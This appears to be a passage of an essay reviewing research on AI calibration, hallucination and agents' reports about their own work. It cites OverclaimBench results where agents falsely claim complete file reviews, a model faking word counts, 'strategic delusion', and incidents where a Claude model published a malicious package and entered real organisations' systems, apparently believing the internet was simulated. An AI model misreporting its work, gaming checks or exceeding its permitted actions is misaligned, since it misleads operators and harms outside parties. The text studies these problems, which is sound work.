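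### Calibration and discrimination

A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are true. It discriminates well if it gives more confidence to its right answers than to its wrong ones. If it rains on 30% of days in a town, a forecaster who predicts a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast is no help in deciding when to carry an umbrella because it doesn't separate rainy days from dry ones.

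*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses three standard measures. Let *cᵢ* be the system's stated confidence in answer *i*, from 0 to 1, and let *yᵢ* be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

- **Expected calibration error (ECE)** measures calibration. Sort the *N* answers into bins of similar confidence. For each bin *b*, with *n*(*b*) answers, take the difference between the share that are right and the average confidence. Then ECE = Σ (*n*(*b*)/*N*) × |right(*b*) − confidence(*b*)|, and 0 is perfect.
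- **AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. Pair every right answer with every wrong one. AUROC is the share of pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties usually counting as half. A perfect score is 1, and confidence that carries no information scores 0.5.
- **The Brier score** responds to both. It is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, (1/*N*) Σ (*cᵢ* − *yᵢ*)², and 0 is perfect.

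In an example from Rabanser and colleagues, two models each answer 100 questions and get the same 70 right. One reports 70% confidence every time, while the other reports 95% when it is right and 30% when it is wrong.

| | Always says "70%" | Says "95%" when right, "30%" when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.125 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | about 0.03 |

The model that always says "70%" is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the user find the 30 wrong answers. The other model is less well calibrated, since its "95%" answers are always right and its "30%" answers are always wrong. Yet a user who checks every answer below 50% will catch every mistake. Poor calibration is also easier to fix. An operator can use a record of past answers to work out how often this model's "95%" answers are right, but relabelling can't separate answers that all have the same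 number. The system guarding the vaults had the first model's problem, since it assigned the same confidence to every diamond.

The Brier score also rewards sincerity. If a system believes that an answer is right with probability *p* and states confidence *c*, it should expect a penalty of *p*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *p*)*c*², which is smallest when *c* = *p*.

A system can use its confidence to decide when to abstain, answering only when that confidence is above some threshold. With a threshold of 50%, the model that gives "95%" and "30%" would answer 70 questions and get them all right, so its gap would fall from 30% to zero. The model that always gives "70%" can only answer everything or nothing. Abstention can therefore close the gap only to the extent that a model's confidence distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones.

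### Why training encourages guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. By the definition used here, the model has no belief about the birthday, because it does not answer consistently. Its reply is a guess stated as knowledge, which is neither a lie nor quite an honest mistake. Most benchmarks use each question only once, which is not enough to distinguish such guesses from false beliefs, so their figures include both.

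Kalai and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, trace these guesses to two stages of training. In the first, called pretraining, a model learns to match the statistical patterns of a large body of text. They prove that the resulting "base model" should make some false statements even if the text contains none.

The proof compares writing with a simpler task, sorting statements into true and false. The test set is half true statements and half random, plausible falsehoods. Any language model can do the sorting if we count a statement as true whenever the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. A model that sorts badly must also write falsehoods:

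rate of false output ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ.

Here |*V*| and |*E*| are the numbers of valid and false statements. Their ratio is small for birthdays, since each person has 364 wrong dates. The term δ measures how miscalibrated the model's probabilities are at the threshold, and ordinary pretraining tends to keep it small.

A base model with well-calibrated probabilities can still write false sentences. For example, if the training text does not give someone's birthday, nothing else in the text reveals it, so the best the model can do is give each date a probability of about 1/365. When it then has to write a sentence stating the birthday, it picks one of those dates and is almost certainly wrong.

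The number of facts that appear only once in the training text indicates how many are missing from it, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of the birthday facts in the text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to be wrong about at least 20% of birthdays. Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) had proved a simpler version, without prompts or the option of saying "I don't know". The calibration in its title refers to the probabilities a model gives to pieces of text. A model that says "I don't know" about every birthday it has not learned can avoid these errors and still be perfectly calibrated in its stated confidence.

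Greater capability does remove some errors, such as those a model makes by not working through the question. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step before answering, spelled out the word and found one. But reasoning cannot produce a birthday the model never learned, so unless the model can look it up, its only accurate answer is that it does not know.

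Models can learn to say "I don't know." Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a database of answers and a calculator, which says "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. Developers could use the later stage of training to teach models to abstain, but the usual tests favor guessing. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

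For example, suppose two models each know the answers to 700 of 1,000 questions, and a guess on any of the others is right one time in five. A model that abstains on those 300 questions scores 70%. A model that guesses scores 76% and ranks higher on the leaderboard, even though it makes 240 false statements. Web search does not remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still raises the expected score whenever the search finds nothing.

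Kalai and colleagues propose that the instructions for each question state a confidence threshold *t*, and that the penalty for a wrong answer be *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If a model's answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected score for answering is *p* − (1 − *p*)*t*/(1 − *t*), which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* at 0.9, the penalty is nine points, so a model that is 80% sure would lose a point on average by answering, while one that is 95% sure would gain half a point. The researchers want established benchmarks to adopt this rule, because a few specialised hallucination tests cannot outweigh all the tests that reward guessing.

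The proof about base models holds under its assumptions. The argument about tests shows that they give models an incentive to guess, but not how much of the guessing in actual models that incentive explains. Developers can also reward abstention in training, regardless of how public benchmarks score it.

### What models know and when they abstain

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, introduces a benchmark that penalises wrong guesses. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. An automated agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and the researchers tried them on leading models to make sure they were difficult. Models have no search or other tools, and are told to answer only if they are confident, because abstaining is better than being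 wrong.

Another language model marks each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton. The correct answer is 24.8, "25" counts as partially correct, and "28" is wrong. If *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and abstaining replies, then

accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*),

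hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*),

net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*).

The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly. It measures how readily a model guesses when it does not have the answer.

When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, GPT-5 shared the highest accuracy, 39%, but had a hallucination rate of 81%. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a much smaller model, had an accuracy of only 16% but a hallucination rate of 26%. Only three of the 36 models, led by Claude 4.1 Opus with 4.8, had a net score above zero, which is the score a model would get by refusing every question.

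Out of every 100 questions, GPT-5 got 39 right and about 49 wrong, while Haiku got 16 right and about 22 wrong. Haiku gave fewer wrong answers mainly because it answered fewer questions. It seems far better than GPT-5 at recognising its limits, but the answers it did give were no more trustworthy, since more than half of each model's answers were wrong.

The table shows the same calculation for later models on the same version of the benchmark. The 2026 figures for GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). For GPT-5.5, the accuracy comes from Artificial Analysis and the hallucination rate from arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026), a personal blog post that quotes Artificial Analysis' data. The last column is calculated from the other two and leaves out partially correct answers.

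| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Share of answers that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | about 58% |
| GPT-5 | 39% | 81% | about 56% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 86% | about 39% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 51% | about 23% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50% | 15% | about 13% |

If we treat the answers as sincere, the last column is the gap on these questions. The gap shrank between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 even though the hallucination rate rose. GPT-5.5 answered more questions correctly, so it had fewer left to guess at, and these were probably harder. GPT-6 Astra answered slightly more questions correctly than GPT-5.5 and guessed much less often. Gemini 4 Argon answered fewer correctly than either of them but had the smallest gap, because it usually abstained when it did not have the answer. More knowledge and more abstention can therefore each narrow the gap. The percentages are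 much higher than they would be on ordinary questions, since Jackson and colleagues chose difficult ones.

Whether Argon or Astra is the better model depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. The benchmark subtracts one point for each, which gives the models nearly equal net scores of 42 and 43. That penalty corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50% in Kalai and colleagues' scheme. With a nine-point penalty, Argon would score about −18 and Astra about −107, while a model that never answered would score zero and beat both. This comparison is a little unfair because the instructions did not mention such a penalty, and the models might have been more cautious if they had. But the nine-point penalty is closer to what a wrong answer would mean for an operator about to wipe a server.

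In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, so newer scores are not comparable with the ones in the table. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports that Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the revised benchmark, at 68%, and a net score of 46. These figures imply that it got about 22% of the questions wrong and that about 24% of the answers it gave were false. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, which imply that it got about 59% of the questions right and that only about 7% of its answers were false. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%.

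In November, a highly accurate model could still have a high hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) places GPT-6.2 Astra second to Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy, but gives it a hallucination rate of 59%. A low rate is not good evidence of capability either. On an earlier edition of Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. It presumably declined almost every question it could not answer, and may have declined many that it could.

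Jackson and colleagues had already found that a model's general intelligence score did not reliably predict a low hallucination rate. How often a model abstains seems to depend largely on how its developers train it. This weakens premise 3 as a prediction about capable systems in general, since a developer can build a more knowledgeable model that still guesses. But Gemini 4 Carbon is very knowledgeable and still abstains often enough to keep its false answers rare.

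Some incentives have changed since Kalai and colleagues wrote. According to Sebastian Raschka, AA-Omniscience accuracy now makes up 10% of Artificial Analysis' main index, and avoiding hallucination makes up 5%. With these weights, a model that gets half the questions right and hardly ever hallucinates would gain from one more guess only if the guess were more likely right than wrong. Another Artificial Analysis index uses multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam and lets models decline to answer. The original exam was one of the nine benchmarks that gave no credit for "I don't know".

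### Two years of agents

Knowing a fact is different from knowing whether a long task has gone well. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, as agents on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, working with files and multi-step reasoning. The researchers also used 26 tasks from τ-bench, in which an agent handles requests from simulated airline customers, such as changing a booking. Each agent attempted every task five times. After each attempt, it reviewed the full record of its session and rated from 0 to 100 how confident it was that it had succeeded.

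Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. On GAIA, agents became better at estimating how often they succeed but not at identifying which tasks they had failed. Rabanser and colleagues warn that this can give users a false sense of reliability, because the average confidence is about right but users get no warning of individual failures.

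All the agents were severely overconfident on τ-bench, and newer Claude models improved only modestly. For most models, keeping only the results in which the agent was most confident gave no higher a success rate than choosing results at random, though Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did somewhat better. On GAIA, most models' confidence was at least modestly useful, so an agent's calibration on one kind of task is a poor guide to its calibration on an unfamiliar kind.

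The τ-bench results are less certain than those from GAIA because they cover only 26 tasks. The researchers left out the other 24 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in them, such as wrong answer keys. Excluding these tasks made the agents look better calibrated, since an agent that is confident and right counts as overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Wrong answer keys may also distort other calibration studies, particularly when the models are good enough to answer the affected questions correctly.

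Rabanser and colleagues also computed an overall reliability score, which averages consistency across repeated attempts, robustness to faults and rewording, and predictability (1 minus the Brier score). Over 24 months of releases, this score rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, although the agents became considerably more accurate. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again.

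Even this small rise may come partly from higher accuracy. The researchers intended their measures to be independent of capability, but the Brier score partly depends on it. A model that is right with frequency *a*, and always states exactly that confidence, has a Brier score of *a*(1 − *a*). Its score improves from 0.21 to 0.09 as accuracy rises from 70% to 90%, even if the model is no better at recognising its mistakes.

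### Whether capability makes reliability redundant

In an appendix, Rabanser and colleagues consider the objection that separate measures of reliability are unnecessary because sufficiently capable models will be reliable anyway. They accept that a model that is always right is also consistent, and that it can be perfectly calibrated by claiming complete certainty every time, but reply that this holds only at perfect accuracy. Current models are far from perfect accuracy on realistic agent tasks, and researchers keep designing harder benchmarks as models improve. Until models are always right, two agents with the same accuracy can be very different to work with. If an agent always fails on the same identifiable tasks, its operator can give those tasks to someone else, which isn't possible if it fails on different tasks each time.

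The reply is convincing for discrimination, but the objection partly holds for calibration, even well before accuracy is perfect. A model that is right 99% of the time can assign 99% confidence to every answer and be perfectly calibrated, so good calibration becomes easy to achieve as accuracy rises. Its AUROC would still be 0.5, so an operator would have to check every report to find the false ones.

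## Agents' reports about their own work

When an agent finishes a job, it usually reports on it, for example by writing, "The migration is done and the old server is safe to wipe." Such a report is harder to get right than a statement of a single fact, because its truth depends on many actions. Suppose a job has 50 steps, each of which goes right 99% of the time, and one mistake anywhere spoils the result. The job then succeeds only about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605). An agent that judged the job by a typical step would be almost certain it had succeeded, but would be wrong about 40% of the time.

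Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, describe further difficulties. An early mistake, such as choosing the wrong tool, can ruin everything that follows, even though the later steps look fine. Tools can also fail or return bad data, regardless of the model's knowledge. The step that caused the failure may be in the middle of a long record, far from the final answer.

A report that the work is "safe" is even harder to get right than a report that it is "done", because it covers everything the agent did not mean to change as well as the changes it meant to make. To be sure that the work is safe, the agent would have to check places that its task gave it no reason to visit.

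### Predicted and actual success

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) measured how well models judge finished work. Agents built on three models attempted 100 programming tasks, which on average required changing 107 lines in about four files. A separate agent, running on the same model but unable to edit files or run tests, estimated the chance of success before, during and after the work. It made the final estimate twice, once with an ordinary review prompt and once with instructions to look for bugs.

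| Model | Actual success | Predicted, ordinary review | Predicted, looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | about 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | about 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | about 47% |

The ordinary reviews also hardly distinguished good work from bad. Their AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.58, and guessing would score 0.5. Estimates made before the work began did slightly better for all three models, although they were based on less information. With only 100 tasks, the difference could be chance, but Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible-looking solution reassures the reviewer. In one task involving a web browser's dark mode, the agent first estimated a 45% chance of success because it was unsure of a setting's exact name. After seeing the finished code, the reviewer raised the estimate to 82%, but the code failed.

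Claude's doubts during the work were no more useful. Its average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, but it fell slightly more on attempts that succeeded than on those that failed.

Asking reviewers to look for bugs lowered their estimates by 12 to 15 points and sometimes led them to the actual fault. An ordinary reviewer gave one small fix an 85% chance of working because it added the missing field in the obvious place. The bug-hunting reviewer noticed that later code would still leave the field out and gave it 25%, and the fix did fail. For GPT, however, the new prompt lowered estimates about equally for good and bad work, so an operator could have improved calibration by simply lowering the original numbers. Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell more for failed work, which would help an operator find it, but the sample is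 too small to be sure of this difference. The bug-hunting reviews also cost more than twice as much as the ordinary ones.

These estimates look more like false beliefs than lies. The reviewer was asked directly about another agent's work and gained nothing by praising it. Favouritism between copies of a model does not explain the results. In a smaller test, GPT and Gemini both rated GPT's code higher than Gemini's, and each was overconfident about both sets of code.

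All three models date from late 2025, and stronger agents succeed more often. A higher success rate would make the same estimates better calibrated, but would not by itself help anyone find the failures.

### A forged success message

An agent can also be wrong because it relied on false information. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) gave agents 519 tasks on copies of seven kinds of website. The agents did each task once on the normal site and once after a change that made the task harder. A competent user could notice each change and work around it. The researchers checked what the website had stored instead of relying on the agents' claims.

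In one kind of change, the site returned a success message but saved nothing. Gemini 3.1 Pro encountered this while returning an item to a shop. It submitted the return, received the fake message and declared the job finished at its fifth step, without opening the order to check its status. The same agent had completed the return on the normal site. An agent can declare a job finished without claiming success, but this one had good reason to think it had succeeded. If it had told the customer that the return had gone through, its report would have been false, though probably sincere.

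The forged message resembles the photograph taped over the vault camera, except that the agent could have learned the truth by checking one more page. It made an honest mistake that Williams's investigative investment would have prevented. The six main agents failed 70% of their runs with a forged message. Across all the changes, in 75% of the failures that the researchers classified, the agent declared the job finished although a required change was missing.

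An agent's declaration that it had finished the job was weak evidence that it had. On the changed sites, 54 to 85% of the runs that agents declared finished had failed. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 55.5% of all its runs there and 54% of those it declared finished, so its declarations gave the user almost no information. Claude Opus 4.7's declarations were more informative, since it failed about 68% of all its runs but 55% of those it declared finished. Some of that difference may come from runs that hit a step or time limit, and not from the agent recognising that it had failed.

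In another 18% of the main agents' failures, the agent made every required change but usually also altered something it should have left alone. For example, an agent may mark all five invoice emails as read but also mark an unrelated message. A report that a task is done therefore doesn't establish that it was done safely.

Yin and colleagues also gave 140 of the tasks to people. On the changes that mainly required checking a result, people's first-attempt success rate fell by 10 points, while the six agents' rates on the full set of such tasks fell by 25 to 39 points. The stronger model from each developer made fewer false declarations than the weaker one. The rate was 65% for GPT-5.4 and 85% for GPT-5.4-mini, but the gap was only three points between Google's two models and between Anthropic's two.

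### Reports that the agent's own record contradicts

The shopping agent had no evidence that the return had failed. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied reports that an agent could have checked against its own record. In their test, OverclaimBench, agents review a collection of files, for example to find security problems in a billing service or to vet a set of mathematical proofs. Each collection is small enough to fit in the model's context. The agents work in ordinary conditions, with working tools and no instruction to deceive.

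The researchers checked the record of each run to see which files the agent had opened. They counted a file as read if the agent had seen even one line that appeared in no other file. An agent *overclaims* if it reports work that its record shows it did not do. If it skipped files and did not say so, the researchers called that an *omission*. They counted both kinds of report as misleading.

In 1,140 runs with 12 models, agents left at least one file unread 67.9% of the time. The report was misleading in 80.4% of those incomplete runs: 52.8% falsely claimed a complete review and 27.5% didn't mention the unread files. The rest admitted that the review was incomplete. The researchers had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted to an incomplete review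 missed even more, but their users knew that defects might remain.

Smyth and colleagues found no effect of capability on misleading reports among incomplete runs in the Claude and GPT families. An important limit on this finding is that it excludes runs in which the agent opened every file. The last column of the table, calculated from their counts, includes those runs and gives misleading reports as a share of all runs. The table lists the models in each family from weaker to stronger.

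| Model | Opened every file | Misleading, of incomplete runs | Misleading, of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 83% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59% | 36% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 75% | 40% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22% | 96% | 75% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18% | 90% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 95% | 56% |

The strongest model in each family misled its users less often than the weakest, mainly because it finished the job more often. When it did not finish, it was not reliably more likely than the weakest model to say so. Greater capability therefore improved the work much more than the reporting. If people give stronger agents longer jobs, the agents may fall short just as often as before.

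The percentages apply only to this kind of task. OverclaimBench has five scenarios, which the researchers made demanding partly because simpler collections of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. They developed the scenarios mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models.

### Lying, carelessness and honest error

Suppose an agent opens 30 of 40 files and writes, "I reviewed all 40 files." There are at least three ways this could happen:

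- **Lying:** the agent believes that it skipped ten files, and would say so if someone asked it neutrally, but it writes the opposite.
- **Carelessness:** the agent writes the sentence without consulting its record, which would have shown it the truth.
- **Honest error:** the agent has a good but misleading reason to believe the sentence, for example because a helper told it that the ten files had been read.

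OverclaimBench cannot separate these cases, because its definition of overclaiming deliberately leaves out intent and the researchers did not question the agents afterwards. Asking an agent in several neutral wordings which files it had opened would help, because its answers would show what it believed, as belief is defined here. But the answers would not be conclusive, since a question can prompt an agent to look at its record for the first time.

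Some of the misleading reports were probably honest errors. Many agents passed part of the work to subagents, which are separate copies of a model, and the main agent may have seen only their summaries. An agent that relies on such summaries resembles the company spokesperson described by Evans and colleagues, who is sincere but misinformed. Anthropic has acknowledged that Claude Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. When Smyth and colleagues required Claude models to use subagents, the models covered more files, but a larger share of their incomplete reviews were misleading. Subagents explain only part of the problem, however, because the GPT models gave misleading reports in nearly all their incomplete runs even when the researchers prohibited subagents.

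Omissions need separate treatment because a report can mislead without containing a false sentence. A report that lists ten security problems but doesn't mention the files the agent didn't read misleads in much the same way as Williams's mail-opener.

For the explicit claims, carelessness is at least as plausible as lying. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward the appearance of finished work, because graders often cannot tell whether the agent did the work or only said it did. Such training could teach a model to lie, but it could also teach it to end every review by claiming the review is complete, whatever it had done. Like the invented birthdays in the research by Kalai and colleagues, that claim would express no settled belief. If false, it would also be what *Truthful AI* calls a negligent falsehood, because the agent could easily have found out that it was false.

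An unknown part of the 80.4% is insincere, so the figure does not measure the gap between sincere and accurate reports. It still weakens premise 3, that systems recognise and report what they do not know. These agents had not read the files, and most had the evidence of this in their context, but they usually did not say so.

### Training on outcomes

If training rewards reports that merely look successful, developers could reward accurate ones instead. One way is to train an agent's stated confidence to match whether the task eventually succeeds. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, tried this with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, in simple text-based games. The agent attempted each task six times and stated its confidence at every step. After each attempt, training used the Brier score to reward each stated confidence according to how close it was to the outcome.

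In ALFWorld, a simulated household, the agent's expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Much of this drop came from the agent learning that it usually fails, but it also got somewhat better at telling successful attempts from failed ones. Among the 10% of early steps the agent was most confident about, the share belonging to successful attempts rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%.

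Hathidara then separated two abilities that an overall score combines: predicting which tasks the agent will fail, and predicting which attempts at the same task will fail. Nearly all the improvement was in recognising difficult tasks, often from the first step. In a second game, TextWorld, the agent also became better at predicting which attempts at the same task would fail, but only near the start of an attempt. A backup agent trained like this might learn that backups of very large databases often fail. That would be useful, but the operator still would not know from it whether last night's backup had failed.

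Zhang and colleagues found a similar limit with a different method. Without changing the agent, they trained a simple statistical model to predict success from 48 features of the run, such as how the probabilities the agent assigned to its own words changed from step to step. On the difficult questions of Humanity's Last Exam, the model's calibration error was 0.031, compared with 0.656 for the agents' own stated confidence. Discrimination hardly changed, as AUROC rose only from 0.614 to 0.644, though it improved more on some easier tests.

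Both methods also need a record of which tasks really succeeded. If nobody can tell whether the work was good, there is no outcome to train on, and if the check is poor, the agent learns to predict the check's result rather than whether the task succeeded.

Even a checker that rewards only valid attempts may make a model less honest for a while. In training runs with such a checker, described in *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), the share of honest answers first fell from between 37 and 51% to between 4 and 15%, then slowly recovered. According to the paper, honesty recovers if the model becomes good enough at the task before it has largely stopped making real attempts. Capability can therefore help in a second way, because an agent that can do the work has less to gain by bluffing.

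### Training models to confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to reward honesty separately from success. A version of GPT-5 Thinking gives its answer and then, on request, writes a second report, called a "confession", on whether it followed its instructions. Training rewards the confession only for honesty, and nothing in it lowers the reward for the main answer. In one example, when a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words, the model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence to make the counts look right, then admitted in its confession that they were wrong.

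*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in only 4.4% of cases on average. The paper argues that confessions work because admitting a known fault is easier than inventing a convincing cover story. In one experiment, the same weak judge graded both the model's answers and its confessions. The model learned to fool the judge with its answers, but its confessions became more accurate, and it eventually admitted nearly all its failures.

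The method works least well on honest mistakes. According to OpenAI, almost all the missed confessions occurred when the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not realise it had made a mistake. Barak and colleagues add that a model may honestly answer the questions people ask and still leave out a problem nobody thought to ask about.

Suppose an agent makes 100 false reports, knowing that 60 are false and believing the other 40. Perfect confessions would expose the 60 but not the 40, which are the only ones that count towards the gap. If the shopping agent had to confess, it could sincerely repeat that the return had gone through. It might mention that it had not opened the order to check, but only if it recognised this as a shortcoming.

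Confessions could still help with the problem OverclaimBench measures, because the agent's record shows which files it opened. Asking the agent to list every file and say whether it opened each one might well correct a careless report. It would also give some evidence of how many inaccurate reports are lies.

### Whether models can report their own internal states

An agent's log records what the agent did, but not always why it believed something. If a model could observe its own internal processing, it might be able to tell an operator that it had assumed a backup was complete without checking. Researchers call this ability introspection, and the evidence that models have it is mixed.

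In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether models could detect changes to their own activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. He added the activation pattern for a concept, such as "dust" or "poetry", and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named the concept about 20% of the time, and it never reported an injected thought in 100 trials without one. Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, did best. Among the others, more capable models did not consistently do better, and later stages of training had a large effect on performance.

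A model can notice that something is odd without looking inward. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials that used the prompt to push a model towards a concept, without altering its activations. Four open-weight models often classed these trials as tampering. They may have been detecting only that their state was unusual.

Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) followed one model, OLMo 3 32B, through its training in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*. They altered the model's activations on one of nine sentences and asked it which one. Early in training the model did no better than chance, at 11.1%, and by the end it was right 89.6% of the time. But a simple classifier that read the activations could already find the sentence 98.3% of the time when the model was still at chance. The task therefore depends on information that is easy to extract,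 and success at it need not mean that the model can report anything else about its processing. When the researchers altered the activations six layers later in the network, the trained model was right only 37.7% of the time.

Other researchers ask models to predict their own behaviour. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) found in *Me, Myself, and π* that models usually predict their own answers better than other models can, which suggests they have some information about themselves that outsiders lack. This ability did not rise steadily with capability either: the older Llama 3.3 70B scored higher on average than Gemini 3 Flash. The tests also involve short predictions, such as the next few words or a choice in an ethical dilemma. *Looking Inward* (2024) found that models struggled to predict their own behaviour involving long outputs such as stories, and an agent's work is usually much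 longer than a story.

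## When a capable model reasons its way to a false belief

An agent that misreports which files it opened could usually correct itself by checking its own record. But a model can reason about the evidence for hours and still reach a false conclusion, because it interprets each new fact in a way that lets it continue what it is already doing. Anthropic, which develops Claude, calls this *biased reasoning*.

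A capable model may reason its way to a false belief, which is a direct objection to premise 1, that more capable systems have more accurate beliefs. Skill at reasoning includes skill at explaining away evidence. A weak model may miss a fact that conflicts with its belief, whereas a strong one can come up with an explanation that reconciles the two. Capability would then make accurate beliefs possible without ensuring that the model forms them.

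### Strategic delusion

Evans and colleagues' argument about strategic delusion gives a reason to expect capable models to reason their way to false beliefs. Suppose a backup has failed. Developers give an agent one point for reporting that the backup finished, because operators like good news, and take away two points if the agent says something it does not believe.

| What the agent believes | What it reports | Reward |
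|---|---|---|
| The backup failed | It failed | 0 |
| The backup failed | It finished | −1 |
| The backup finished | It finished | 1 |

The deluded agent scores highest, and it doesn't have to plan this. Training strengthens whatever habits precede a reward, which would include reading unclear logs as good news. Evans and colleagues thought this could happen by accident, or that a developer could cause it deliberately. They compared it to the self-serving biases that lead people to say false things without meaning to deceive, and warned that AI systems might show much stronger versions.

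False beliefs can also lower an agent's reward, which limits the argument. If the agent later has to restore the records and loses points when it can't, training will favour reading the logs correctly. Strategic delusion is therefore most likely where the reward doesn't depend on whether the belief is true. This may be the case for beliefs about whether a rule really applies, or whether the people on the other end of a connection are real.

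### The Claude incidents

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests. Each test was a "capture-the-flag" exercise, in which the model has to find hidden information on a fictional company's network. The instructions did not say which systems were off limits. They did say that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

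The most worrying case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package on a real public registry. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Early in the run, the model wrote in its reasoning that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution." It then decided that the internet it could see was a simulation. It did not recognise the organisations that had certified its connections, although they were genuine, and it took the systems' 2026 date as a sign of staging. When automated security scanners installed the package, the model described them as scripted actors in the exercise.

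In July, Anthropic wrote that Claude had believed everything it first encountered was part of the simulation. The company judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't behave as its developers intend. On that account, the model made an honest mistake because someone had given it false information. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) left open whether the models had knowingly disregarded signs that the systems were real.

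Anthropic withdrew the July account in September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. It conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed. METR, an independent evaluator, agreed to investigate all four incidents with access to the transcripts and staff. Anthropic ran the experiments in the September assessment itself, and language models graded many of the results.

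### What Mythos 5 made of the evidence

The researchers checked whether Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence. They showed separate instances of the model each command result from the incident on its own, without the rest of the session. These instances judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly described the results that way in only about 1% of its actions. It described them as part of the simulation in 72% and did not address whether the system was real in 27%.

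The contrast is a little less damning than it looks. Nobody had asked the original model to classify anything, and it had been right to give some weight to the statement that it had no internet access, which the separate instances did not see. But that statement should not have outweighed everything else indefinitely. Suppose it made a simulation 1,000 times as likely as the real internet, and each later sign was twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. After *k* independent signs, the odds in favour of a simulation are

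1,000 / 2^*k* to 1.

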